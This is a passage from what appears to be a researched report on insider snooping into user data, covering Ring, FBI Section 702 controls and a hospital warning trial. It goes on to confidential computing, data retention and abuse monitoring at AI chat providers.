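| Before September 2017 | Every employee and hundreds of contractors | An employee watched recordings belonging to at least 81 women |
| September 2017 to February 2018 | Support agents needed the customer's consent; hundreds of other staff and contractors did not | An employee found a colleague's camera through her email address and watched her videos |
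| February 2018 to February 2019 | Engineers also needed a business reason | A contractor built an unauthorised route into Ring's systems; an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about the customer's recordings; another employee began watching people through cameras he had given them |
| After February 2019 | Most staff and contractors needed the customer's consent | The employee who had given people cameras continued until he left in September 2019 |

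Known incidents rose from one to three as Ring tightened its rules, but the first was by far the largest. The September 2017 change covered only support agents, though the man who prompted it seems to have been an engineer. Four months later, another employee used access that Ring had left in place. Limits on opening videos also do little to stop someone with a valid reason to see a recording from talking about it, which may be what happened with the ex-husband.

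Ring learned of all these incidents because somebody reported them. The FTC alleged that the company had "no idea" how many others there were, since it did little to monitor access before February 2019 (or January 2018, according to another part of the complaint). We therefore can't calculate how much each step reduced misuse. The safest conclusion is that limiting access made it harder to browse thousands of strangers' videos, but each partial limit still left someone else able to misuse their access.

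Ring (2023) denied breaking the law and said it had dealt with these matters promptly, well before the FTC began asking. The dates partly support this, since Ring made all three changes years before the settlement. But the FTC alleged that Ring made the February 2018 changes partly to appeal to potential buyers, and Amazon bought the company that month. If the FTC is right, the prospect of a sale helped bring about a restriction that Ring had not imposed after discovering that a man was watching 81 women.

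### What the FTC required

Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million, and Law360 (2024) reported that $5.6 million would go to customers whose videos its staff had viewed. Ring neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) also required Ring to delete recordings that staff had reviewed for research before March 2018, along with any models or algorithms built from them unless deletion was technically impossible.

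For 20 years, Ring may let people view customers' private recordings for only five reasons: the law requires it, someone is investigating a suspected crime, Ring needs to defend its legal rights, it is necessary or appropriate to prevent harm or financial loss, or the customer has expressly agreed. Accepting the terms of service doesn't count as agreement. Reviewers must be trained and must attest that they will view recordings only for the stated purpose. Ring must log and monitor all access to recordings and check at least once a year that each worker still needs access.

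An outside assessor must test all this every two years. The FTC can reject Ring's choice of assessor, and the assessor can't rely mainly on what Ring's managers claim. These terms are stricter than New York's settlement with Uber, which relied partly on Uber's own assurances.

Under the order, Ring only has to report an incident to the FTC if it affects at least 10 accounts or if another law already requires Ring to notify a government body. A case like the one in January 2018, when an employee watched one colleague's videos, might therefore go unreported. Ring must give the FTC its first assessment but only has to provide later ones if the FTC asks.

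### A warning the same night

Ring's history has no comparison group, so we can't tell what would have happened without the restrictions. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) reports a trial with a comparison group at a large US academic medical centre. It included 444 employees whom the hospital's monitoring system had caught opening patients' records without permission between January and July 2018.

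The hospital identified 444 employees who had opened a record without a known work purpose. On the night of the lookup, it emailed 219 of them to say that it had identified them and that the lookup was a privacy violation. The other 225 received no email. Nobody faced discipline until the trial ended.

| | Warned | Not warned |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 219 | 225 |
| Employees who did it again | 4 (2%) | 90 (40%) |
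| Further improper lookups | 4 | 326 |

The warning cut the share of repeat offenders by about 95%. Of the 326 further lookups in the unwarned group, 313 involved the same patient as before. These employees were mostly following one person's care, probably a relative, colleague or acquaintance, rather than browsing. This resembles how tech workers look up former partners, and it suggests that one early message can prevent a long series of visits to the same account. A drawback of the trial was that the hospital watched 90 people keep opening patients' files and didn't step in.

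The paper describes the study as nonrandomized but also reports that the warned employees were selected randomly, without explaining how. Its description of the statistics mentions Medicaid costs at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals, which are unrelated to the trial, and looks like text left over from another paper. Culbertson worked for Protenus, which sells hospitals software for detecting this kind of snooping. A gap of 2% against 40% is still unlikely to be an accident, but these problems are a reason to want a second trial.

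Employees caught in January also had almost seven months to reoffend before the trial ended, while those caught in late July had only a few days. Warned and unwarned employees were caught on the same days, so this uneven follow-up should distort the 2% and 40% rates more than the gap between them.

All of these employees had already snooped once, so the trial doesn't show how many people a warning system deters from starting. It also relied on the monitoring system to spot repeat offences, so it could have missed warned employees who asked a colleague to look instead. An email would mainly alert paid spies that they had been detected. Ali Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter questioned him.

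### How the FBI reduced improper searches

The best figures on requiring written reasons and second approvals come from the FBI. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans. FBI staff may search these communications for a named American only if they have specific facts suggesting that the search will find foreign intelligence.

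Staff often broke this rule. In 2020 and 2021 the Justice Department identified improper searches for information about members of Congress and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, according to its inspector general's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). The FBI then changed its systems, training and approval rules several times. Its own audits found that 96% of searches followed the rules after the changes of 2021 and 2022, up from about 82% before, HSToday reported. In April 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly every search on an American. The compliance rate has since reached 98.5%, according to a federal privacy board's findings summarised by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. An official fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives 98.9%.

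The number of searches on Americans also fell, from about 57,000 in 2023 to 5,518 in 2024. It rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). If 1.5% of the 2025 searches broke the rules, about 110 were improper. The Justice Department found several thousand improper searches across 2022 and 2023.

Some of the drop may be in useful searches. FBI and Justice Department staff told the inspector general they feared that colleagues were no longer running searches they should run and might miss a threat. If a tech company made lookups this awkward, its safety team might likewise fail to check accounts that needed attention.

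The FBI's evidence concerns carelessness more than snooping. Many early violations came from staff misunderstanding the rule, and most recent ones were mistakes such as typing errors. Someone who knows a search is wrong and wants to run it anyway may respond differently to the same controls. The FBI also introduced several changes close together, so it is hard to tell which one worked, although their order gives some clues.

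### Least privilege

Least privilege means limiting which records each worker can open as well as who has a login. At Ring, a support agent who needed one customer's video could also open videos from thousands of customers who had never asked for help. A company can prevent this by tying access to a support case. A Ring engineer working on an outdoor floodlight camera could see inside bedrooms, which a company can prevent by separating indoor from outdoor footage.

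A system's default settings matter too. Until summer 2021, the FBI's search tools included the Section 702 collection unless the user opted out, and some staff searched Americans' messages without realising it. The FBI then changed the tools to exclude the collection by default. A tech company could similarly hide message content on account pages until an employee asks for it. Google Cloud partly does this by showing its customer support staff only less sensitive details, such as storage folder names.

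Engineers can bypass a restricted tool by writing a program that reads the data directly. Google Cloud therefore requires another person to review software before it runs on systems that hold sensitive data. A similar rule at Ring might have stopped the contractor who built a private connection to customers' videos, but only if it covered that kind of connection.

Restricting access can't prevent misuse by employees who still need it. The support workers who sold Coinbase's records needed to open customer records for their jobs, and abuse investigators need access too. There is also no public count of misuse before and after a company reduced the number of people with access. Facebook could have provided one by publishing how many people had access, and how many it dismissed for misuse, in the years after Stamos proposed his cuts.

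### Written justification

Requiring workers to give a written reason before they open user data forces a snooper to lie and gives auditors a record to check. By 2018, according to Gizmodo, managers at Facebook were reading the reasons staff gave for opening profiles. The security engineer who boasted on Tinder worked there under those rules, so he had either invented a reason, found a way around the tool, or exaggerated.

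In 2019 the FBI began requiring staff to justify searches on Americans but let them choose from a menu of common reasons, and large violations continued. In 2021 the court that oversees the programme doubted that a menu choice amounted to a statement of facts, and that autumn the FBI made staff write an explanation in their own words. In 2023 it began requiring the explanation before the search ran, rather than before the results appeared. Compliance improved after the FBI removed the menu, though other changes took effect at about the same time.

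Both this approach and the Google engineers' advice to replace free-text reasons with case numbers give the checker something specific, though they seem to conflict. A menu entry such as "subject of an investigation" fits almost any search, and so does "helping customer". A person can check a sentence that names particular facts, and a program can check a case number. The FBI can rely on people because it runs 7,413 searches a year, or about 140 a week, and the Justice Department reviews all of them. A company with thousands of lookups a day needs a program to check them.

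### Second-person approval

Requiring a colleague's approval before an employee can open data stops that employee from acting alone. The FBI's evidence for this control is strongest for bulk searches, where one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. In June 2021 the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval to run 100 or more searches at once, and in 2023 it extended the rule to bulk searches of any size. Justice Department reviewers found no large bulk job that broke the search standard in 2023. AI providers could apply the same rule to any job that runs a model over many users' chats, where a single insider could do the most damage.

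Who approves a search also matters. Congress allowed supervisors to approve individual searches, but the FBI has accepted approvals only from lawyers. Compliance improved afterward, and DOJ OIG cited that improvement when it urged caution about changing the practice. A lawyer outside the team has less reason to approve a request out of friendship. But the FBI's system only requires the searcher to type in the approver's name and the date, so a dishonest searcher could presumably make them up and hope the later audit missed it.

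Google Cloud's documentation is inconsistent about when access to customer data needs another person's approval. Under its guiding principles, all access needs approval, but its list of conditions includes approval only "if required by the tools". The difference could be large if many tools don't require approval. Two bribed workers can also approve each other's requests, and managers can get approval for tracking they ordered themselves.

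### Consent-gated access

Customer consent controls let staff open a customer's data only after the customer agrees, so an employee who looks up a former partner has no request to justify it. Ring introduced this control for support agents in 2017 and for most staff in 2019. Only one known incident continued after that, and it involved cameras that the employee had given out himself. If he had also set them up, he may have kept a login that restrictions on Ring's own tools would not affect. The lack of later cases is only weak evidence that the control worked, because Ring had relied on tips to find misuse.

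Business customers of Google's Gmail and Drive can demand the same protection. Google sends the customer's administrator a request that lists the data its staff want to see and lasts for 5, 15 or 30 days, according to Google's *Access Approvals*. The administrator can refuse the request or withdraw approval early, but may be deciding on access to another employee's email.

Consent works well for support requests. Anthropic also uses a form of it, letting people read chats for training only if the user has opted in. Consent doesn't work for investigations, because it makes no sense to ask a suspected fraudster or a user who seems to be planning violence for permission to look. The FTC accepted this at Ring by letting staff view videos without consent when investigating suspected crime. An insider who wanted to avoid asking the customer would therefore try to pass a lookup off as an investigation.

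### Time-limited emergency access

Emergency access is a deliberate exception to the other controls, so most of the protection comes from ending it quickly. If an engineer needs it twice a month for four hours each time, permission that expires automatically leaves the data open for 96 hours a year instead of 8,760, or about 1% of the time. Misuse would fall by a smaller proportion, because a snooper can wait for the next outage or claim that one has begun.

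Even during an outage, Google Cloud lets in only engineers on its approved list. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether expiry dates on access reduce misuse. Expiry dates would not have helped at Ring, where staff had permanent access.

### Log review and anomaly alerts

Logs prevent misuse only if somebody reads them and acts on them. Uber had a monitoring system and stopped using it within a year. Automated alerts make logs manageable to review, but misuse is so rare among lookups that most alerts will be false. Suppose a company's staff open 100,000 accounts a day and 10 of those lookups are misuse. An alert system that catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate lookups would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than 1 alert in 100 would be real.

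Matching lookups to support cases first greatly reduces false alarms. If 95% of the lookups match a case and are excluded, about 5,000 remain, and the same system produces about 50 false alarms and 8 correct alerts. Roughly one alert in seven would then involve misuse. This calculation assumes that no snooper has a matching case, which wouldn't hold for a support worker who looked up a customer's record properly and then sold it.

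The hospital trial supports this control as well as the email, since the hospital could warn people only because its system had flagged them that day. Facebook's alerts led to most or all of its 52 dismissals. Human review can still fail, as it did at Ring, where the supervisor who heard about the man watching 81 women thought the volume was normal. Google Cloud's security investigators work outside the engineering teams, so they have less reason to assume that a colleague's odd lookups are part of the job. Alerts remain poor at catching a single lookup or misuse by the people who run them.

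### Notice to the person looked up

Facebook tells its own employees when a colleague opens their profile. Engineers had traditionally opened one another's accounts to fix bugs and test features, according to Business Insider, so staff were especially exposed to snooping.

Estonia offers something similar to its whole population. Plantera's *With the data tracker, visibility prevents misuse* describes a government site where people can log in and see which officials opened their records, when and why. If a doctor looks up a neighbour, the neighbour can see that. Maarja Kirss of the Estonian data protection regulator thinks the tracker deters misuse because officials know that people can check. That is plausible, but it is a regulator's opinion, and there seem to be no figures on snooping before and after the tracker was introduced.

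The tracker doesn't cover private companies. It has also confused people, because state computer systems automatically requested more data than the law allowed. ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported that someone might see lookups by doctors they hadn't visited in some time. The entries exposed illegal data sharing, but users who see many unexplained entries may stop looking. An AI provider would have to leave automated processing out of a similar tracker, or users would see an entry every time a safety filter scanned a chat.

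### Training

Training helps people who would follow the rules if they understood them. It probably helped at the FBI because so many violations there came from misunderstanding. Since 2022, FBI staff have had to complete a yearly course to keep their access. Training can do little to stop people who already know the rules. Barksdale surely knew he shouldn't taunt teenagers with their own chats, and police and NSA staff snooped despite their training. A record of training makes it harder for a worker to claim ignorance later.

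### How strong the evidence is for each control

This section ranks the controls below by the quality of the evidence on each, not by how much misuse each could prevent. Removing an employee's access is the surest way to stop them misusing it, but nobody has measured the effect well across a whole company.

| Rank | Control | Best evidence | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Log review with a prompt warning | Hospital trial: 2% reoffended, against 40% without a warning | One hospital; covers repeat offences only |
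| 2 | Second-person approval | Justice Department reviewers found no large improper bulk searches at the FBI in 2023, after lawyers began approving them | Other changes came at about the same time; mostly careless errors |
| 3 | Least privilege | Ring's largest known case came when everyone had access | No count of the cases Ring missed |
| 4 | Written justification | FBI compliance rose after written reasons replaced a menu | Came with other changes; snoopers can lie |
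| 5 | Consent-gated access | One known incident continued at Ring after February 2019 | Ring had relied on tips to find misuse |
| 6 | Training | FBI misunderstandings became rarer | Came with other changes |
| 7 | Notice to the person looked up | The Estonian regulator believes it deters | No figures |
| 8 | Time-limited emergency access | Google's description of its own design | Nothing on misuse |

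The order of the middle rows is a judgement. Approval ranks above written justification because the FBI's first version of written justification failed, while bulk searches improved once lawyers had to approve them.

### Dismissal and prosecution

Dismissal ends a worker's access, but the threat of it doesn't seem to deter everyone. MySpace had a policy of no second chances and still had to fire staff for misuse. The hospital trial suggests that knowing someone has noticed may deter employees more than a harsher penalty, although the warned employees probably also feared losing their jobs.

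A company whose only penalty is dismissal may hesitate to punish minor cases. The FBI suspends a worker's access to the raw data immediately after any violation, even an innocent one, while it reviews the incident. Workers who are repeatedly careless can lose that access permanently or be reassigned, and the FBI refers suspected deliberate misuse to its internal investigators. Some official penalties are very small. In 2020 Estonia's regulator fined a police officer €48 for searching a police database for private purposes, according to GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*.

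Prosecuting employees who misuse data has been harder in the United States since the Supreme Court decided Nathan Van Buren's case on 3 June 2021. Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, looked up a licence plate for money. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. The law defines this as using permitted access to obtain information that the user "is not entitled so to obtain".

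The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that the two sides disagreed about the meaning of the word "so". The government read it as "in those circumstances", which would make it a crime to open a permitted record for a forbidden purpose. Van Buren read it as "by using a computer", so someone allowed to open a record on a computer would not commit the offence by opening it for a bad reason. The Court agreed with Van Buren by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States* summary of the holding, the offence requires obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to the user, such as particular files, folders or databases.

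Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, compared the case to trespass, where someone allowed on land for one purpose can break the law by using it for another. His view is closer to how most people would see an engineer reading a former partner's messages. But the government's interpretation was too broad, because it could also have covered an employee who played a game on a work computer against company policy.

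Under the ruling, whether an employee who misuses data commits a crime depends partly on what the company lets that employee access. At Ring in the summer of 2017, every employee could open every video, so the man who watched 81 women probably committed no offence under the Act. He probably would have committed one if he had broken through a technical block that required the customer's consent. The Court left open whether a written rule alone can put data off-limits, and it is unclear how judges would treat someone who got past a block by typing a false case number.

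Other laws cover some insiders. Abouammo's convictions included acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and a worker who sells data may commit wire fraud or steal trade secrets. Health privacy law protects hospital records, but it generally doesn't cover what someone tells a consumer chatbot. An employee who is allowed to open a user's chats and reads them out of jealousy, without selling or publishing anything, may not have committed a federal crime.

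## Can an AI provider make user content unreadable to its own staff?

Access controls still let some staff read user content, so a bribed reviewer or a manager looking for a leaker can get to it. A provider could go further and build its systems so that no employee can open a user's chats. Apple, Meta and Google have come close to this for some AI features. As of early December 2026, the ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not work this way.

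### Why ordinary encryption falls short

WhatsApp encrypts each message on the sender's phone, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt it, so the company can't read the messages it carries. With a chatbot, the company is the recipient, so OpenAI would still have the text even if it encrypted every message in transit, as Axios noted in *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025).

The model needs readable text. Researchers can compute on data without decrypting it, but this still seems far too slow for a large chatbot. Companies encrypt stored chats, which helps if a thief steals a disk but does little against insiders, because staff use the company software that holds the keys.

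Servers that decrypt incoming traffic are another weak point. Apple's description of its own system, *Private Cloud Compute*, warns that it is very hard to know what such a server does with user data while someone is debugging it. Ali Alzabarah had the kind of job at Twitter that involves this debugging.

OpenAI has promised "client-side encryption" that would make ChatGPT messages inaccessible even to the company. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) noted that this could mean either that OpenAI never has readable text on its servers or that it only encrypts the saved history after the model has answered. Encrypting only the history would stop an employee from looking up a former partner's old chats, but not from watching a server while it handles new ones. OpenAI does not seem to have released the feature.

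The simplest way to keep text from a provider is to run the model on the user's phone. Google says that phones have traditionally processed sensitive data themselves, but that newer features need larger models that run in data centres.

### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing lets a data centre run an AI model while keeping its own staff from reading user content. It uses processors that encrypt a program's memory and stop the machine's operator from looking inside. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Meta (2025) describes how Private Processing, its system for WhatsApp AI features such as group chat summaries, uses one.

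1. The phone contacts Meta's servers through a relay that hides its IP address, using an anonymous credential instead of the user's account.
2. The protected machine sends an attestation, a signed proof of what software it is running. The proof contains a measurement, which is a checksum of the code. Changing the code changes the checksum.
3. The phone compares the measurement with a ledger that a third party keeps. If they don't match, the phone doesn't connect.
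4. The phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that only it and the protected machine can use.
5. The model reads the messages inside the protected machine, sends back an encrypted summary and discards the text.

The messages are readable for a few seconds, but only inside a machine that Meta's staff can't look into. An engineer who wanted to read them would have to change the software, but that would change its measurement, and phones would not connect.

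Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software keeps user content private. If the approved version secretly saved a copy of every request, the check would still pass. Outsiders therefore need to be able to inspect the code.

### Apple, Meta and Google

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple required the system to keep no user data after answering, enforce its protections technically, give staff no privileged access, prevent anyone from targeting a particular user, and let outsiders verify all of this.

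The rule against targeting matters a great deal for limiting insider misuse. Suppose an insider compromises one of 10,000 machines, and a user sends 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year. If the system assigns requests to machines at random, on average fewer than one of that user's requests will reach the compromised machine in a year. If the insider could steer the user's requests, all 7,300 would go there.

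In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using processors from Intel and Nvidia. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's devices will trust only software that Apple has approved, even on Google's machines. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of the hardware, and the most sensitive parts need proofs that rely on at least two independent vendors. Apple said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so early requests may have had weaker ones.

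Meta's Private Processing runs on AMD processors and Nvidia chips. In 2026 WhatsApp added a private way to talk to Meta AI called Incognito Chat. PPC Land describes Incognito Chat as using the same protected hardware. Of the protected services, it is the closest to an ordinary chatbot.

Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 on its own AI chips. According to The Hacker News (2025), staff have no command-line access to the chips, and other companies run the relays that hide users' IP addresses. Google's *Private AI Compute* names two modest features on Pixel phones, suggestions from Magic Cue and summaries in the Recorder app.

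Apple's system is probably the easiest for outsiders to check, because Apple says it publishes all the software and gives researchers access to live machines. Meta and Google have relied more on security firms they hired, though Meta also uses a third-party ledger.

### What outside reviewers found

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Meta's system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity (*Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025). Those eight could have let attackers bypass the privacy protections, according to the firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Meta fixed most of the 28 issues before launch. CyberInsider noted that the flaws had weakened the system's resistance to insiders as well as outsiders.

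Several of the lessons apply to any such system. If a machine loads files that the measurement doesn't cover, an insider who can edit them could change what the machine does without changing its proof. Meta's attestation also didn't guarantee that a proof was recent, and without that guarantee an attacker may be able to present an old proof as current. A less severe flaw involved changing the encryption keys, because a company that gave one user a different key from everyone else could recognise that user's requests.

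Google hired NCC Group, another security firm, to examine selected parts of its system. NCC found that the timing of traffic through the relays could identify users under certain conditions. Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once that it is hard to single one out. That seems reasonable if the attacker is a lone snooper, but less so if it is a government with time and access to the network.

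The hardware is another weakness. Researchers have published attacks on protected processors, and some of them need physical access, which data centre workers have. InfoQ (2025) quoted a commenter who warned that the chip maker holds keys it could share, willingly or under compulsion. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says users also have to trust network operators and abuse-monitoring systems, and argues that private AI clouds offer real benefits but weaker guarantees than end-to-end encryption.

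Users must also trust the company's app. Meta writes WhatsApp, so it could in principle release a version that copied messages before encrypting them. A junior engineer could hardly do this alone, but senior managers could order it. Confidential computing therefore protects users better from a single employee snooping than from tracking ordered by the company. Such tracking would still require altered software, which outside researchers might notice.

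### Leaving less to read

Providers can also protect chats more easily, by storing fewer of them. If a company keeps chats until users delete them, an employee who decides after a break-up to read a former partner's conversations may find three years of them. With a 30-day limit, the employee would find only a month's worth. The limit protects less against an employee who looks every week.

Axios (2025) reported that ChatGPT's temporary chats don't appear in the user's history or train models, but that OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2025 that encryption would probably start with these chats, without giving a date. That would make sense because ChatGPT doesn't need to remember these chats.

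Some business customers can get zero data retention. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company does not keep these customers' prompts or answers after processing them, so staff have nothing to review later. OpenAI makes an exception for images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires the company to report such material. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, that company also keeps flagged content and anything under a legal hold, under any retention arrangement.

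With zero retention, a provider promises not to keep user content. The text may still be readable on an ordinary server while the model works, and a customer can't verify from outside that the provider deleted it. Confidential computing lets the user's device check the server's software before sending anything.

OpenAI masks personal details in chats before Project Lily's reviewers read them, but some details remain visible. OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter is not an anonymisation tool. The filter is small enough to run on a user's device, so an app could mask names before sending the text and restore them in the answer. This would work for a complaint letter, but a chatbot can't give useful medical advice if the app hides the symptoms.

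Companies can also answer many questions about usage without opening any chats, as Anthropic does when it uses Clio for its public usage reports. But reports about groups of chats can't show whether a particular answer was rude or wrong, so companies still pay people to read some chats.

### Catching abuse without reading chats

Abuse monitoring is the strongest reason providers give for keeping content. An attacker may send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through, and each may look harmless alone. Anthropic gave this example when it began requiring 30 days' retention for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, even for businesses that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says no staff can read the retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as when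 software flags something, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing. The customer either keeps its own content or stores it with OpenAI, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal.

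Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. Businesses can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and have their own staff review any flags, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The company planned a phased rollout from autumn 2026 and offered eligible customers zero retention in the meantime. The 30-day rule otherwise still applied to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic added to the list in November, according to its *Covered Models*.

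Neither announcement explains how monitoring software can read encrypted text while staff can't. Something has to decrypt the text first. If that happens inside protected hardware, customers could check the software themselves, but on ordinary servers they would have to trust the provider. OpenAI said it would publish a technical paper in September 2026.

These systems also move some of the insider risk to the customer. A bank's security team can now read what the bank's employees typed, and one of its analysts could misuse that access as easily as an OpenAI employee could. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* said that customers had only ever objected to who did the review. It also said that Anthropic had not disclosed the length of its monitoring window, so it is hard to judge what an attacker could hide by working slowly.

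The approach is hard to extend to individuals. A business that receives an alert can investigate a stolen login, but alerting a private user who is planning an attack would achieve nothing. OpenAI's new system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

### Memory, training and agents

A chatbot can't recall last month's conversation unless it was stored. A provider could encrypt memories with a key on the user's phone and have the phone send the key to a protected machine for each conversation. This is harder for agents. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are always on and have their own computers (OpenAI, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*, 2026). They may be working while the user's phone is off, so a server would need a way to unlock the data without the phone.

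Training conflicts more directly with a promise to keep nothing. When Apple introduced its system, Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) pointed out that keeping no data works when a model only answers requests, but probably can't work if the company also trains on them. A provider could train inside protected hardware, but it would still have to store the chats, and it would have more trouble investigating why a model had learned something odd. Barczentewicz's *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* says OpenAI might also have to limit some forms of advertising. These drawbacks help explain why the protected services so far are mostly small features on phones.

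### When a court wants the logs

In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, as evidence in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business software that used OpenAI's models. It did not cover Enterprise customers, Edu customers or customers with zero retention, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025).

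The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025, except for logs from accounts linked to dozens of named websites. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, apart from data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Users elsewhere who deleted a chat that summer therefore could not rely on it being gone 30 days later.

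The Times also asked to read chats, at first 1.4 billion of them, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The two sides later agreed on a sample of 20 million with personal details removed, but OpenAI then offered only chats that a search had found relevant. In November 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over the full sample, and the district judge upheld the order in January 2026. The court accepted that users had real privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, the removal of personal details and a confidentiality order protected them well enough, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

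OpenAI complied. The law firm Anderson Kill noted that the sample left out temporary, deleted and Enterprise chats. Masking personal details in 20 million chats is bound to leave some errors. If one chat in ten contained a personal detail and the software missed 2% of them, 40,000 chats would still show one. The readers were the other side's legal team, so OpenAI's controls on its own staff could protect users only partly.

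In March 2026 the judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described them as recently discovered. If OpenAI had lost track of them, that is also a problem for insider controls, because a company can't properly restrict access to chats it doesn't know it has.

A provider can't hand over text that it never kept or can't decrypt. But Barczentewicz warns that a court or government could order a company to weaken its protections for future conversations. A regulator investigating a dangerous answer may also need the conversation, and a provider without access could offer only its software, its access records and whatever the user chose to share.

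### Should some staff keep access?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the strongest case against making user content completely unreadable to staff. Staff access didn't prevent the shooting, since OpenAI chose not to call the police, but without that access nobody at the company could have argued for calling them.

Software makes too many mistakes to decide alone whether to ban users or report them to the police. Plans to hurt someone are so rare among millions of chats that most alerts would be false, as with alerts for staff snooping, and passing them all on would send police after many innocent people. Users banned by mistake also need a person who can read what they wrote. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems of these systems.

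The case against staff access is that very few chats need a human reader, but if staff can search stored chats by user name, a jealous or bribed employee could read anyone's. Logs and approvals reduce that risk but can't remove it. People who expect staff to read their chats may also avoid asking about an illness or an abusive partner.

OpenAI's plan for client-side encryption suggests a compromise. Software would check conversations, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small, highly vetted team. If protected hardware enforced these limits, staff could read a flagged threat but couldn't look up a former partner's conversations. That would remove the kind of access behind most snooping cases at earlier companies.

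Somebody would still have to write the rule for what gets flagged, and a manager hunting a leaker could widen it to include conversations with journalists. A company could publish the rule and let users' devices check that servers follow it, as they already check the software. But publishing the rule would also show attackers what to avoid. That risk seems worth taking for threats of violence, since most people who make them aren't studying the detection rules. Cyberattackers probably would study them, so for cyberattacks the company could publish only the categories and let outside auditors inspect the details.

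### What is covered today

As of early December 2026, the protection a user gets depends mostly on the product. The rules in the last row date from 2025 for every product except ChatGPT.

| Product | Can the provider's staff read the content? |
|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence requests sent to Private Cloud Compute | The design prevents it |
| WhatsApp features that use Private Processing, including Incognito Chat | The design prevents it |
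| Magic Cue and Recorder summaries that use Google's Private AI Compute | The design prevents it |
| OpenAI models for businesses with zero retention | OpenAI stores nothing to read, apart from flagged images |
| Claude Fable 5 and later, for businesses | Approved reviewers can open flagged content; some customers have zero retention for now |
| Ordinary consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and Grok | Yes, authorised staff or reviewers can read some chats |

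## What do the past cases predict for AI providers?

Staff at every large AI provider can still read some ordinary chats, so the record of earlier technology companies applies to these providers. Dismissals at Facebook and Google give rough rates of misuse. But the forecast also depends heavily on how many people can open users' chats, and no AI provider seems to publish that number.

### A forecast for 5,000 people

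Take an invented provider where 5,000 people can open user content. Facebook fired 52 people for misusing data over about 27,900 person-years in 2014 and 2015. At that rate the provider would catch about nine people a year:

5,000 × 52 ÷ 27,900 ≈ 9.3 cases a year

Google's narrow rate for 2020, an estimated 3.6 dismissals for misuse of systems among 135,301 employees, gives a far lower figure of about one case every seven or eight years:

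5,000 × 3.6 ÷ 135,301 ≈ 0.13 cases a year

Google's rate is too low for this forecast because it is calculated per employee, including employees without access to user data. If a tenth of Alphabet's employees had access, the rate per person with access would be ten times higher, and the forecast would rise to about 1.3 cases a year. A forecast should therefore multiply Facebook's rate by the number of people with access and Google's rate by total headcount.

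### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Fortune (2026), which cited the Financial Times. There seems to be no later public count. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which cited the company's registration filing. Neither company seems to publish its total number of contractors.

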